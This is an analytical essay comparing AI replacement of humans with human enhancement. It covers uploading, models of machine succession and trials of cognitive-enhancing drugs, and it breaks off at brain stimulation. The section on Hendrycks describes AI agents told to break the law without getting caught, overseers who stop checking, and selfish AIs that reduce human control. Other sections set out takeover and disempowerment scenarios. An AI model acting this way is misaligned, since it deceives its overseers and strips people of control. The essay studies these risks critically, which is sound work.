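# Replaced by AI or enhanced: two transhumanist futures and the question of who remains human

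## Replacement, enhancement and uploading: the terms and their origins

Transhumanism is the view that people may and should use technology to overcome human biological limits. Its supporters hope for longer lives, better health and stronger minds. In *What is Transhumanism?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) described it as a break with the assumption in most political thought that human nature stays fixed, while societies can redistribute wealth, improve their tools and change their customs.

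Transhumanism combines a prediction with a value judgement, and a reader can accept one without the other. Bostrom's one-line definition was once only that people can and should use technology to transform their condition. In an April 1998 message headed *Transhumanist Declaration*, he replaced it with a prediction that technology will dramatically transform the human condition, followed by the claim that overcoming biological limits by rational methods is a good thing. Many opponents accept the prediction. Bostrom's *A history of transhumanist thought* (2005) calls them bioconservatives, people who oppose using technology to expand human capacities, and remarks that they worry more about the technology succeeding than failing.

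Transhumanist writers describe two main routes beyond present humanity. Machines may replace humans, or people may improve their own abilities through drugs, genetic modification, implants, partnership with AI or the transfer of their minds to computers. Writers use many of the same terms for both routes, which causes a lot of confusion.

### The terms

Cognitive enhancement means raising a person's mental abilities above their normal level by any technical means. It differs from therapy, which treats illness, so a drug that restores a patient's failing memory is therapy but becomes an enhancement when a healthy student takes it. *A history of transhumanist thought* includes drugs for memory and concentration, genetic engineering and closer human-computer interfaces among the techniques that existed in 2005 or could be expected within a few decades. A brain-computer interface is a device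 that reads signals from the brain, writes signals to it, or does both.

Intelligence amplification (IA) uses computers to extend human thinking, whereas artificial intelligence, when contrasted with IA, means machines that think on their own. The same program can serve either purpose. A chemist who asks a language model for ideas and then chooses among them is amplifying her own intelligence, but a laboratory that lets the model choose the experiments has moved some way towards letting the machine think on its own. Superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds the best human performance in virtually all domains, whether it started out as a machine or as a person.

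A posthuman is a being that descends from humans or was made by them, and whose capacities far exceed those of any present human. The word "transhuman" comes from the futurist FM-2030, who used it for a "transitional human" on the way to becoming posthuman. His signs of the condition included prostheses, in vitro fertilisation and a globetrotting lifestyle. Bostrom complained that nobody had explained why a nose job and frequent flying should bring anyone closer to posthumanity.

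A whole brain emulation is a computer model of a particular brain, detailed enough to reproduce what that brain does. An upload is a mind that runs as such an emulation. *A history of transhumanist thought* describes uploading in three steps. First, a scanner records a brain in sufficient detail, perhaps by imaging thin slices of the tissue under microscopes. Researchers then use the scan to reconstruct the network of neurons and combine it with computational models of each type of neuron. Finally, a powerful computer runs the resulting model, and the uploaded mind either controls a robot body or lives in a virtual world. Transhumanists disagree about whether the upload would be conscious and whether the original person would survive.

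Merger is the proposal that humans join with AI so closely that the two form one mind or agent. It begins as enhancement, but if the machine part came to do nearly all the thinking, the result might be hard to tell from replacement. Replacement is an outcome in which AI systems take humanity's place, whether or not humans die out. Successionism is the view that replacement would be acceptable or good, which is different from expecting it to happen.

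### Five cases, from mild to radical

A child born from a selected embryo is one of the milder cases. Parents having IVF test several embryos and implant one for its genes. Bostrom's history gives the example of two embryos that differ only in a gene that predisposes to asthma, and parents could in principle select for intelligence in the same way. The parents choose which child will exist without altering the embryo, so no one becomes cleverer than they were before.

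An adult with a brain implant is a different case, because a particular person existed before the change and remembers it. The crystallographer J. D. Bernal, in *The World, the Flesh & the Devil* (1929), counted clothes and spectacles as additions to the body but thought the "decisive step" would come when a foreign object entered living tissue.

Suppose next that surgeons replace a patient's neurons one at a time, each with an artificial part that does the same job, while the patient stays awake. No single operation makes a noticeable difference, but by the end no biological brain cells remain. Bernal had this idea too. He wrote that replacing an organic brain cell with a synthetic apparatus "would not destroy the continuity of consciousness", but he gave no argument for this.

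The scanned copy is the upload described above. It may end up as exactly the same machine, running exactly the same pattern, as the patient whose neurons were replaced. The two would then differ only in how they reached that state. If the scan leaves the original brain unharmed, the original person and the copy can both claim the same life.

An AI trained on human writing is at the far end. It has absorbed much human language and thought, but it doesn't continue any particular person's memories or plans. Some writers nevertheless regard such machines as humanity's offspring, as the roboticist Hans Moravec regarded the robots in *Mind Children* (1988).

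The line orders these cases by their distance from ordinary human birth and an ordinary human body, not by whether an earlier person survives. The embryo and the trained AI are at opposite ends, but neither is a continuation of an earlier person. The cases between them involve an existing person who might not survive.

### Three senses of "remaining human"

When people ask whether someone would remain human after such a change, they may be asking about identity, about species or about value.

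Philosophers use "numerical identity" to mean being the same individual over time, which is different from being exactly similar. Two new coins from one mint are exactly similar, but they are still two coins. On a popular account, a person stays numerically the same through psychological continuity, an overlapping chain of memories, intentions and character that links the person at different times. If that account is right, a scanned copy has a serious claim to be the person whose brain was scanned, but it has no such claim if identity depends on the living body.

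Species membership depends on descent and bodily make-up. The selected child and the adult with the implant both belong to the human species. An upload has no cells or genome, so even if it remembers a human childhood, it is not a member of the species in the ordinary biological sense.

The value sense of "human" concerns whatever makes human life worth having, and people disagree about what that is. The philosopher Jonathan Glover, whom Bostrom quotes, singled out the features of human nature that contribute to self-development and self-expression, to certain kinds of relationship, and to consciousness and understanding. He thought technology might extend some of them. The bioethicist Leon Kass worried about losing subtler things, such as the meaning of the life cycle or of work. A trained AI could be human only in this sense, if at all.

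People can also be human in the senses of biology and personal identity but not in the sense of value. In Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* (1932), the citizens are biologically human, and each remains the same individual from one day to the next. Their rulers have discouraged high art, individuality and romantic love, and have used biotechnology to limit people's capacities. A reader who finds that world inhuman is objecting to the loss of what is valuable in human life.

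Moral status is a further question. A being has moral status if its interests count for their own sake, and many people grant it to animals. An upload would not lose its moral status merely by leaving the human species.

### Losing control and dying out

"Replacement" also covers several outcomes that would affect people very differently. In control succession, AI systems replace humans in steering the future, while in experiential succession, they replace humans as the beings whose experiences give the world value. Humans could lose control and still live on for millennia. They could also die out and leave the world to machines that feel nothing, which would be control succession without experiential succession.

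The English author Samuel Butler, the earliest writer discussed here, already described loss of control without extinction. In June 1863, under the name Cellarius, he published *Darwin Among the Machines* in *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. He wrote that people were creating their own successors and would become to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man". He thought people would probably be better off that way. He expected the machines to treat people kindly because they would need people to feed them, repair them and build their young.

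This argument rests on dependence, and Butler saw how it might fail. He noted that machinery was already helping to make machinery, and he thought nothing would please people more than to see it do so unaided. His letter ends with a call for the immediate destruction of every machine. He added that if anyone said this had become impossible, that would prove the servitude had already begun. It is hard to judge how seriously he meant any of it.

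Enhancement can lead to violence as easily as machines can, so violence does not distinguish the two futures. Bernal imagined that scientists and technicians, perhaps a tenth of the world's population, would rebuild their bodies and draw away from everyone else. He gave this scheme, or something like it, about an even chance. In one version, the altered people are obliged "in self-defense" to reduce the numbers of the unaltered. In another, they leave for space, and the unaltered keep an earth so cleverly managed that they never notice they are living in a "human zoo". Elsewhere in the book, Bernal has the original human stock dwindle gradually and without violence until it survives perhaps as a curious relic.

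The bioethicists George Annas, Lori Andrews and Rosario Isasi feared violence between posthumans and unmodified people, so in 2002 they proposed that the law treat inheritable genetic modification of humans as a crime against humanity. They expected posthumans to see unmodified people as fit for slavery or slaughter, and thought the unmodified might attack first. Transhumanists agreed that such violence would be an atrocity but denied that improving health or memory was likely to lead to it.

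The term "existential risk", standard in risk analysis, does not clearly cover the replacement of humans by machines. Bostrom defined an existential risk in 2002 as one whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Machines that people built on Earth are arguably Earth-originating intelligent life. On that reading, the death of every human would not by itself meet the definition if the machines went on to flourish. Successionists and their critics dispute whether the machines would then have realised the potential that matters.

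### From Huxley to the Transhumanist Declaration

The biologist Julian Huxley gave the movement its name in his essay *Transhumanism* (1957), which defines the new belief as "man remaining man, but transcending himself". Bostrom credits him with the first use of the word, though the Canadian philosopher William Douw Lighthall had used it in 1940. The means Huxley proposed were modest by later standards: education, better towns, a population policy and techniques of spiritual development, with no implants or thinking machines. Dunér (2025), in *Julian Huxley, Evolutionism and the History of Transhumanism*, interprets his project as a "religion for the future" that tried to join the humanist idea of a human core with the evolutionary idea that humans are a work in progress.

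Huxley's phrase "remaining man" can hardly mean remaining in the same species. On his last page he expects an existence as different from ours as ours is from that of Peking man, whom biologists now assign to a different species, *Homo erectus*.

Two research programmes, IA and AI, took shape around machines in the 1960s. The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider proposed the IA programme in 1960, in which people and computers would think in partnership. On the AI side, the statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual task would also surpass them at designing machines, and would set off an "intelligence explosion". By the late 1980s and 1990s, such forecasts included dates. *The History of AI Rights Research* (Harris, 2022) lists Moravec, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky and the inventor Ray Kurzweil among those who argued that AI would overtake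 human intelligence early in the twenty-first century. The novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge wrote in 1993 that the means to create superhuman intelligence would arrive within thirty years and that the human era would end soon afterwards, although he counted IA among the possible routes.

Bostrom and the British utilitarian thinker David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, partly to make the movement academically respectable. *The Transhumanist Declaration* (Baily, Sandberg and colleagues, 1998), one of the association's two founding documents, has 22 named authors and favours wide personal choice about enhancement. The version that the association's successor, Humanity+, adopted in 2009 also advocates "the well-being of all sentience", including that of future artificial intellects. An earlier wording, which Harris reproduces, listed artificial intellects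 first, ahead of humans. A successionist can build on that clause, but the declaration also warns of futures that lose most or all of "what we hold valuable" and adds that not all change is progress. It therefore does not settle whether a world in which machines do well and humans are gone would be good.

Three questions therefore need evidence. Could any form of enhancement let people keep pace with AI? Would an enhanced or uploaded person still be the same individual, and still be human, either in species or in values? How should the answers change what counts as a good future, especially for people who would have to choose between staying as they are, changing themselves and handing over to AI?

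## Models of how machines could replace people

Whether enhanced people could keep pace with AI depends partly on how machines would replace them. Writers have proposed several models, each of which starts with premises about technology and incentives and describes a mechanism that would lead from them to an outcome. These models can show what would follow if their premises were true, but not whether the premises are true. Nobody can check the models against a past case because no such replacement has ever happened.

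### Good's intelligence explosion

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses people at every intellectual task. Designing machines is one of those tasks, so he argued that each such machine could design a better successor, leading to an intelligence explosion.

Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, had already explained how engineers might reach the starting point. Evolution took billions of years to produce the human baby, but human forms have existed for only about the last million years. Good inferred that the hard part was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the intelligence of a baby would then cost many times more, but going on to "the baby Newton and better" would add only a small percentage to the cost. He guessed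 that all this would happen by 1978. Three years later he thought it more likely than not to happen within the twentieth century. The failed dates count against his estimate of how hard it would be to build the lizard-level machine, but they don't affect the argument about machines that design machines.

That argument is also incomplete, because Good's definition guarantees only that the machine can improve on human designs, and an explosion depends on how quickly each improvement leads to the next. Suppose the first redesign takes two years. If each later one takes half as long as the one before, any number of redesigns will fit into four years, but if each takes twice as long because the easy improvements have gone, the fifth alone will take 32 years. Even a very clever designer would also have to wait for factories and laboratory experiments.

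Good saw some of these difficulties. He wondered whether a brain above a certain size would become impossible to organise, as some businesses do. He also wondered whether a selfish machine would refuse to design its own replacement, and suggested letting it improve itself instead. He thought machine intelligence probably had no ceiling, but if it did, the main hope of explosive progress would lie in "specially bred men and women", who might find out how to break through it.

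Later models of self-improving machines often leave society out. Ishizaki and Sugiyama's 2025 model, for example, assumes no outside disruption apart from limited resources. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, considers this assumption highly unlikely to hold, because technology develops inside societies that react to it.

Good predicted an intelligence explosion in which machines would overtake people, but he left open whether they would also replace them. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), he wrote that the explosion might lead to utopia or to the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving people. In 1965 he called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under control.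 He also wanted there eventually to be only one such machine, controlled by the United Nations, because rival machines might come into conflict.

### Moravec's robot heirs

Moravec based his forecast on a long trend instead of a sudden explosion. In *Mind Children* he estimated the brain's power at about ten trillion calculations per second by comparing the human retina with computer programs that did similar work for robots, then scaling the result up to the whole brain. He extended the fall in the price of computing until machines that powerful became cheap, and concluded that robots with human intelligence would be common within fifty years. In *Robot* (1999) he raised his estimate to a hundred trillion instructions per second and described four generations of general-purpose robots, about ten years apart, with minds comparable to those of a lizard, a mouse, a monkey and finally, around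 2040, a human.

In Moravec's model, a company that uses robots can undersell one that employs people, so robots take over production and, in time, management and research. He expected people on Earth to live in comfortable retirement on taxes from fully automated companies. Beyond Earth, where he expected no such restraint, machines would compete and evolve freely. People could turn themselves into machines to join them, so a few of these machines would once have been human.

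His forecast treats computing power as the main obstacle. If the obstacle is instead knowing what to program or how to train the machine, cheap hardware may arrive long before the robots do. The retirement also depends on the robot companies continuing to obey tax law for generations after people have stopped contributing anything the companies need.

### Competition that selects against enjoyment

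In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom examined how competition might affect minds once people could copy and edit them. He supposed that uploads and artificial minds could multiply quickly, that no authority limited how they did so, and that many of the things people value, such as play, art and friendship, take up time that a rival could spend on work. In one scenario, minds that only work outcompete minds that also enjoy themselves.

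In another, uploads gradually stop doing their own thinking. An upload doesn't need to know arithmetic if it can buy time on a better arithmetic module, and the same may be true of language, planning and memory. Eventually the modules trade services with one another and no conscious mind remains. These uploads would have started as people who enhanced themselves, and each purchase would have made them more productive.

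A small difference in growth is enough to produce such a result. In an invented example, minds that make time for pleasure own 99 per cent of all resources and grow 3 per cent richer each year, while minds that only work own the other 1 per cent and grow 4 per cent richer. The minds that only work would own half of everything after about 475 years and more than 99 per cent after 1,000. The pleasure-loving minds would have lost their influence, but they would still be far richer than when they started, provided that their property rights held and growth did not run into limits on land or energy.

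It is less clear that enjoyment and consciousness would be handicaps. A mind that likes its work may do it better than one that doesn't. If consciousness comes with certain kinds of intelligent processing, a competitor could not drop it to save money. Bostrom himself suggested that some pleasures might survive as displays, as the peacock's tail has, because only a healthy and capable mind could spare the resources for them.

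His remedy was a singleton, his term for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or a powerful AI. A singleton could tax or forbid the most ruthless ways of competing, and no outside rival could punish it for doing so. It would have to exist before the ruthless competitors became too strong to govern, and if it governed badly, nobody could replace it.

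### Hendrycks on selfish AIs

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) applied the theory of natural selection to the AI systems that companies build and sell. Selection needs variation, some retention of traits across generations, and differences in fitness. Hendrycks argued that AI agents will meet these conditions because developers make many different systems, copy the ones that do well and abandon the others. He expected competition to reward selfish agents, which pursue their own interests with little regard for humans.

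An AI could be selfish in this sense without malice. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on Hendrycks's paper, gives the example of an AI that reduces human control by helping people develop more intelligent AIs that happen to be harder to interpret.

Hendrycks illustrated the mechanism with a fictional story. Companies give their agents goals, such as planning a marketing campaign, together with side-constraints such as "don't break the law". A less scrupulous company tells its agent not to get caught breaking the law. That agent may rarely break it, but it has more options than its rivals and does better when breaking the law is an advantage. Human overseers stop checking the agents after months without having to correct anything. Companies give the agents control of bank accounts and the power to hire and fire, and those that hold back lose business. Millions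 of AI generations could pass within a human lifetime, so selection would have plenty of time to work. People who improved themselves through their children's genes would be far slower, since each step would take decades.

Hendrycks also told a happier story, which he considered highly improbable. A single laboratory discovers how to build human-level AI, sells it so cheaply that nobody bothers to compete, and happens to employ trustworthy researchers. People are safe in this story because one company has a monopoly. The difference between the two stories supports Bostrom's view that the most important factor is whether anyone can limit the competition.

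The weakest step in the argument is the one from selection to selfishness. Selection favours whatever traits the environment rewards, and people have used it to turn wolves into obedient dogs. If customers refuse to buy agents that deceive them, and courts impose fines larger than the profits from crime, then lawful agents are fitter. Hendrycks answers that competition between companies and between states erodes such rules. This is plausible where a government fears a rival will overtake it, but much less so in markets that one regulator controls. His own proposals include careful design of the agents' motivations and institutions that encourage AIs to cooperate.

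*Technology will destroy human nature* (2012), an essay on the researcher Kaj Sotala's website, compares AIs with "Spiegelman's monsters". These were strands of RNA that the biologist Sol Spiegelman kept in conditions where only copying speed mattered. Over many generations the strands lost most of their genes, because shorter strands copied faster. The essay suggests that AIs that ignore human life and property might similarly beat AIs that protect them. But Spiegelman's strands could lose their genes only because he supplied everything they needed. AIs that ignored human property would face owners, police and other AIs, at least at first.

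### Hanson's economy of uploads

In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) worked out what would happen if the copies were human. He assumed that designing an intelligent machine from scratch is very hard, and that scientists will learn to model small parts of the brain before they understand the whole. They could then upload a person, if that is technically feasible, and the upload could do a human job. Human skills would still be worth paying for, because no AI could yet replace them.

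Hanson's example is an upload who works as a contract lawyer. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her, and she agrees if she thinks the copy's wages would make its life worth living. If wages are high enough, the copy can even borrow the price of its own hardware and repay the loan. Such offers remain attractive to her as long as wages exceed her minimum. Most uploads might refuse, but a few willing ones are enough to push wages for contract lawyers down to about the lowest that any upload will accept. Many contract lawyers would then be copies of the same person.

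Hanson later told Gizmodo that once factories could make computers for uploads quickly, the wage for a job would fall to the sum of three costs: the cost of renting and running the hardware for one brain, the cost of training a worker divided by the number of trained copies, and any extra payment needed to get two productive uploads to compete for the job.

Some invented figures show how far wages could fall. Suppose a human contract lawyer earns $100,000 a year and needs $20,000 to live on. The hardware for an upload costs $2,000 a year, and the extra payment is $500. Training costs $500,000 and stays useful for ten years, which is $50,000 a year split among all the trained copies.

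| Trained copies | Hardware | Training, per copy | Extra payment | Wage per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2,000 | $50,000 | $500 | $52,500 |
| 100 | $2,000 | $500 | $500 | $3,000 |
| 10,000 | $2,000 | $5 | $500 | $2,505 |

Even a single trained upload undercuts the human lawyer. With 10,000 copies, the wage is about an eighth of what a human needs to live on, and employers have no reason to pay a human more for the same work.

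Economists often answer fears about automation with the principle of comparative advantage. Two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything, because each can concentrate on what it gives up least to produce. Suppose that in one day an upload with a robot body can draft 100 contracts or cook 100 meals, while a human can draft one contract or cook ten meals. The human should cook, but the upload costs about $7 a day, so the labour in each of its meals costs about 7 cents. A human who sells ten meals at that price earns 70 cents a day and needs about $55. Comparative advantage therefore guarantees that a person can gain something by trading, but not that they can earn a living wage. People would be better protected while hardware was scarce, or in work that uploads could not yet do. Hanson expected cleaners to keep their jobs longer than programmers, since the first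 uploads would have only crude bodies.

Owning capital is a better defence. If the lawyer has $400,000 invested at 5 per cent, she receives $20,000 a year and can live without a job. Hanson expected total wealth to grow, so her investments might well rise in value. A colleague who owned only her ability to work would be left with $2,505. Hanson therefore advised people to spread their wealth across shares and property, and to look for ways to sell part of their future wages in advance. The economist Bryan Caplan, in a post on Econlib, agreed that humans could keep living standards well above subsistence even if their wages fell to that level, while the far more numerous intelligent machines earned only enough to keep running.

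To help people with no capital, Hanson preferred taxing uploads and their copies, and giving the proceeds to those who lost out, over a ban. He admitted that, measured per copy, this would tax the poor to benefit the relatively rich. Without a world government, he thought, a ban would only delay uploading until some country allowed it. By then, cheaper hardware would make the change more sudden and give the first uploads a larger advantage. A world government could limit copying, but Hanson doubted that it could prevent secret copying.

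The workers who take the jobs in this model are uploaded copies of people. They remember human childhoods, and some may have been lawyers. Uploading is the most radical form of enhancement, and here it displaces biological humans who decline it or are not worth copying. Hanson told such people to get used to the idea of "leaving a rich but marginalized lineage".

Selection would also change the uploads. Investors would look for capable people with extreme and pliable values, who would work hard for little and repay their loans. Hanson expected successful uploads to regard the deletion of a copy as not much worse than forgetting a drunken party, and to find children a poor investment. A summary of his later book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes ems, his word for emulated people, who work most of the time for near-subsistence wages. Most are temporary copies that end after a short task. Caplan,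 writing on Econlib (2016), asked why employers would not copy the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics with hardly any personal life. If they did, he argued, Hanson could not infer how ems would behave from how ordinary humans behave. Bostrom (2014), in *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, an excerpt from his book *Superintelligence*, warned readers against projecting their own feelings about endless work onto an emulated worker.

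Hanson's premise that uploads would come first now looks doubtful. In a talk on *The Age of Em*, he said that AI researchers with at least twenty years in their field typically told him it had covered 5 to 10 per cent of the distance to human ability in that time. At that rate, reaching human ability would take two to four centuries, but AI has moved much faster since then. The wage argument still holds if AI comes first, because a company can copy a trained AI as easily as an upload, but the cheap workers who displace people would never have been people themselves. Hanson recommended the same investments for either outcome.

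### Gradual disempowerment

Hanson's investors need courts to enforce their property rights, and Moravec's pensioners need a government that taxes robot companies for their benefit. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues question whether institutions would keep serving people this way. They extend Samuel Butler's idea that machines would treat people well as long as the machines needed them. They argue that economies and states have served human interests largely because they could not function without people.

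In the United States, wages and other payments for labour have made up about 60 per cent of national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent. Companies therefore have to attract human workers and please human customers. States need people to pay taxes, staff the administration and serve in the army. Kulveit and colleagues follow the historian Charles Tilly, who argued that this need made states more responsive to their citizens. Even a dictator needs guards, who may refuse an order or join a coup.

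AI weakens these ties whenever it replaces a worker, an official or a soldier, even if no AI seeks power. Companies and states adopt it to keep up with their rivals. The effects spread from one part of society to another. For example, a company that profits from replacing its staff can spend some of the profit on lobbying against rules that would prevent such replacement.

AI could also remove a safeguard against harmful ideologies. In the past, an ideology that ruined its followers tended to die out with them, because ideas needed human minds to spread. If AIs pass ideas to one another, a deeply anti-human ideology could flourish without human believers.

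Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay prosperous or grow richer but lose their share of influence. They compare this to Indigenous cultures in North America, some of which are producing more elaborate art than ever but have little influence in the countries around them. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Absolute disempowerment would also threaten Hanson's investors, since a portfolio that doubles in value buys less food if food prices rise tenfold.

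Wages may give no early warning that AI is replacing people. In a simplified model from Kulveit and colleagues, wages first rise as AI takes over more tasks, then collapse before automation is complete. One possible explanation for the rise is that cheap machines make the remaining human work more valuable, until too little of it is left. People would then feel best off while they still had the power to strike.

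Kulveit and colleagues argue that if governments taxed AI companies to give everyone an income, this would shift the problem rather than solve it. Citizens would depend on the government for money, instead of the government depending on their taxes. They point to rentier states, which rely on oil revenue and similar income and tend to be less answerable to their people.

Norway is a counterexample, since it was an established democracy before it found large oil fields in 1969 and has remained one. Good institutions can evidently survive when the state depends somewhat less on its citizens. But Norway still needs Norwegians to run its hospitals and defend its borders, so it is only weak evidence about a state that needs nobody. Pensioners are a similar case. They do well without working, but the people who pay for them expect to be pensioners one day.

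Jedlička objects that scenarios of gradual decline contain only feedback that makes matters worse. He finds it implausible that a society would move towards catastrophe without serious opposition. He argues that people respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened, just as depositors who expect a bank to fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money. Fear of losing control could therefore produce mass movements, bans or violent conflict long before AI was able to run an economy. This objection weakens the case for a smooth decline more than the case for decline itself. Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and resist, and answer that resistance would need governments and public opinion, which the same economic pressures would also affect. Neither side has settled the empirical question of how strong the opposition would be at each stage.

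Enhancement would slow this process only if it kept human labour worth paying for. Neither companies nor the state would need a person who has become twice as productive but still costs more than an AI that does the same work.

### Sutton's argument that succession is inevitable

Richard Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards. In September 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that succession is inevitable, and gave four steps:

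1. No government or organisation gives humanity a unified point of view, and there is no consensus about how the world should be run.
2. Researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence and will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

Patel said that he agreed with all four. The argument is more general than the other models because it doesn't depend on uploads, wages or any particular path, but it offers less support for its premises. The claim that power follows intelligence fits the relation between humans and other animals. It fits human societies less well, since the cleverest people seldom govern them, and laws and inherited wealth can keep power with those who already have it. But the gap between a superintelligence and a human might be more like the gap between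 a human and a chimpanzee, and then the comparison with animals would be the better guide.

International coordination would be most likely to prevent the third step, in which researchers go on to superintelligence. Governments could agree on one technology despite the lack of consensus Sutton describes about how to run the world. In Montreal in 1987, governments that disagreed about much else agreed to limit the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. A treaty on superintelligence would be much harder to keep, because a country that broke it might hope for a decisive advantage, whereas few countries had much to gain from the old refrigerants. Coordination would have less effect on the second step, since ideas about intelligence can spread from any university. Preventing the fourth would mean keeping power away from superintelligences that already existed, using rules written by less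 intelligent people.

Sutton's word "inevitable" also means that a coordinated restriction would have to last indefinitely to refute him. If a treaty held for fifty years and then failed, his conclusion would still come true, only later. This is why Bostrom thought in terms of a singleton and not a treaty.

One of Sutton's recommendations fits badly with his argument. He told Patel that change should be voluntary rather than imposed on people. Succession can be voluntary only if people who don't want it can refuse and have their refusal respected. But if nobody can coordinate well enough to prevent succession, it is hard to see who would protect those who refuse.

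Sutton expects succession "to AI or to AI-enabled, augmented humans", although he is known as an advocate of handing over to machines. All four steps of his argument could hold in a world where the most intelligent beings were enhanced people, so the argument gives no reason to expect machines to win instead. But according to the fourth step, enhanced people would keep power only if they were more intelligent than any AI that existed alongside them, not just more intelligent than people are now.

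## Experiments with drugs, brain stimulation and genes

In experiments, drugs and brain stimulation have improved the thinking of healthy adults only slightly. Genetic methods could in theory achieve far more, but the evidence for that comes mostly from calculations.

### A year of school as a yardstick

Researchers usually express such gains in standard deviations, which measure how spread out people's scores are. IQ scores have an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so a gain of 0.2 standard deviations corresponds to 3 IQ points. The conversion is rough, because most drug trials test narrow skills such as recalling a list of words, while an IQ score combines many skills.

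School provides a useful comparison. A meta-analysis by Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018) pooled 42 data sets covering more than 600,000 people. *Education, intelligence and Alzheimer's disease* gives its result as a gain of about 1 to 5 IQ points for each extra year of education. The estimate depends on the kind of study. According to *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability*, the gain was 5.23 points for children who started school a year earlier, 2.06 for an extra year of basic schooling and 1.20 for an extra year of higher education.

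The figure for higher education is the least reliable. Such studies compare people who had the same test score when they were younger. Any single score is partly luck, so those who went on to university may already have been somewhat more able than their scores showed.

A school reform in Norway provides stronger evidence. Between 1955 and 1972 the government raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine, and areas made the change at different times, more or less at random. Researchers could therefore compare young men from areas that had changed with those from areas that had not, using the tests that all of them took for military service. *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* reports a gain of 3.7 IQ points per extra year of schooling in a sample of over 100,000.

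### Stimulants

Students and employees who want to think better mostly use three prescription drugs. Doctors prescribe modafinil for narcolepsy, methylphenidate (Ritalin) for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), and d-amphetamine for one or both, depending on the country. *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?* (Roberts, Jones and colleagues, 2020) pooled 47 studies that compared a single dose with a placebo in healthy adults who were not short of sleep.

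Methylphenidate raised performance by 0.21 standard deviations, or about 3 points on the IQ scale. It improved recall (0.43), sustained attention (0.42) and the ability to hold back an automatic response (0.27). Modafinil raised performance by 0.12, a little under 2 points, and had a clear effect only on updating working memory, the short-term store people use while thinking.

The average effect of d-amphetamine was also 0.21, but the results varied so much that the true effect could be zero or twice as large. Roberts and colleagues concluded that the drug produces no improvement, which their data don't establish.

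The other estimates may be too high. Twenty-two papers did not report the figures the meta-analysis needed, and many of them had found no effect. A separate meta-analysis, *The Efficacy of Modafinil as a Cognitive Enhancer* (2019), combined 19 trials and put modafinil's effect at 0.10. All these gains also wear off with the drug, whereas the Norwegian conscripts took their tests years after the extra schooling.

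The modafinil trials can also be interpreted more favourably. Many laboratory tests are so easy that healthy people score near the maximum without the drug, which leaves little room for improvement. Battleday and Brem (2015), in *Modafinil for cognitive neuroenhancement in healthy non-sleep-deprived subjects*, found mixed results on basic tests but consistent benefits for attention, learning and skills such as planning on more complex ones. If they are right, the averages understate how much the drug would help with demanding work.

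In *Not so smart?*, Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023) tested methylphenidate, d-amphetamine and modafinil on a demanding task, the knapsack problem. Participants see 10 or 12 items, each with a weight and a value, and have four minutes to choose the most valuable set that stays within a weight limit. Picking the items with the most value per unit of weight often fails, because another combination may make better use of the limit. Forty adults aged 18 to 35 attended four sessions at least a week apart. At each session they took one of the drugs or a placebo, and neither they nor the experimenters knew which.

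The drugs made people try harder without making them more successful. Participants found the best solution about half the time, with no significant difference between drugs and placebo, but the average value of their knapsacks fell slightly on the drugs. On methylphenidate, they spent almost as long on the easiest problems as they did on the hardest ones after a placebo. They also moved more items in and out, and gained less from each move. Their first full knapsack had less in common with the best one, which suggests they searched less systematically.

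People who had been more productive than average on the placebo tended to be less productive than average on the drugs, and vice versa. A drug that helps weaker performers and hinders stronger ones does not extend the upper end of human ability, which matters for the comparison with AI. But the trial used one task, one dose of each drug and only 40 people. Bowman and colleagues also set out no hypotheses in advance and chose the statistical models that best fitted their data, so the reversal needs independent replication.

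Evidence on exams is no more encouraging. Sambeth, Toth and Blokland (2025), in *Methylphenidate (Ritalin) does not improve exam performance in an experimental setting*, gave 75 students four short texts to study and tested them on the material a day later. One group took methylphenidate before studying, another took it before the exam, and a third took only placebos. Their average scores were 39.4, 40.9 and 37.8 out of 72, differences that were not statistically significant. But with about 25 students in each group, the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. The 3.1-point gap between the pre-exam and placebo groups is roughly 0.36 standard deviations, which is larger than the average effect in the meta-analysis.

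Many users are nevertheless convinced that the drugs work, perhaps partly because they improve how people feel. In *Methylphenidate as a cognitive enhancer in healthy young people*, Batistela, Bueno and colleagues (2016) tested a range of doses and found no effect on cognition but an increased sense of wellbeing.

### Electric currents through the scalp

Transcranial direct current stimulation (tDCS) passes a weak, steady current between electrodes on the head. The current is meant to make brain cells easier to excite, so that practice has more effect. To test this, experimenters train everyone the same way but give some people sham stimulation, with the electrodes in place but little or no current.

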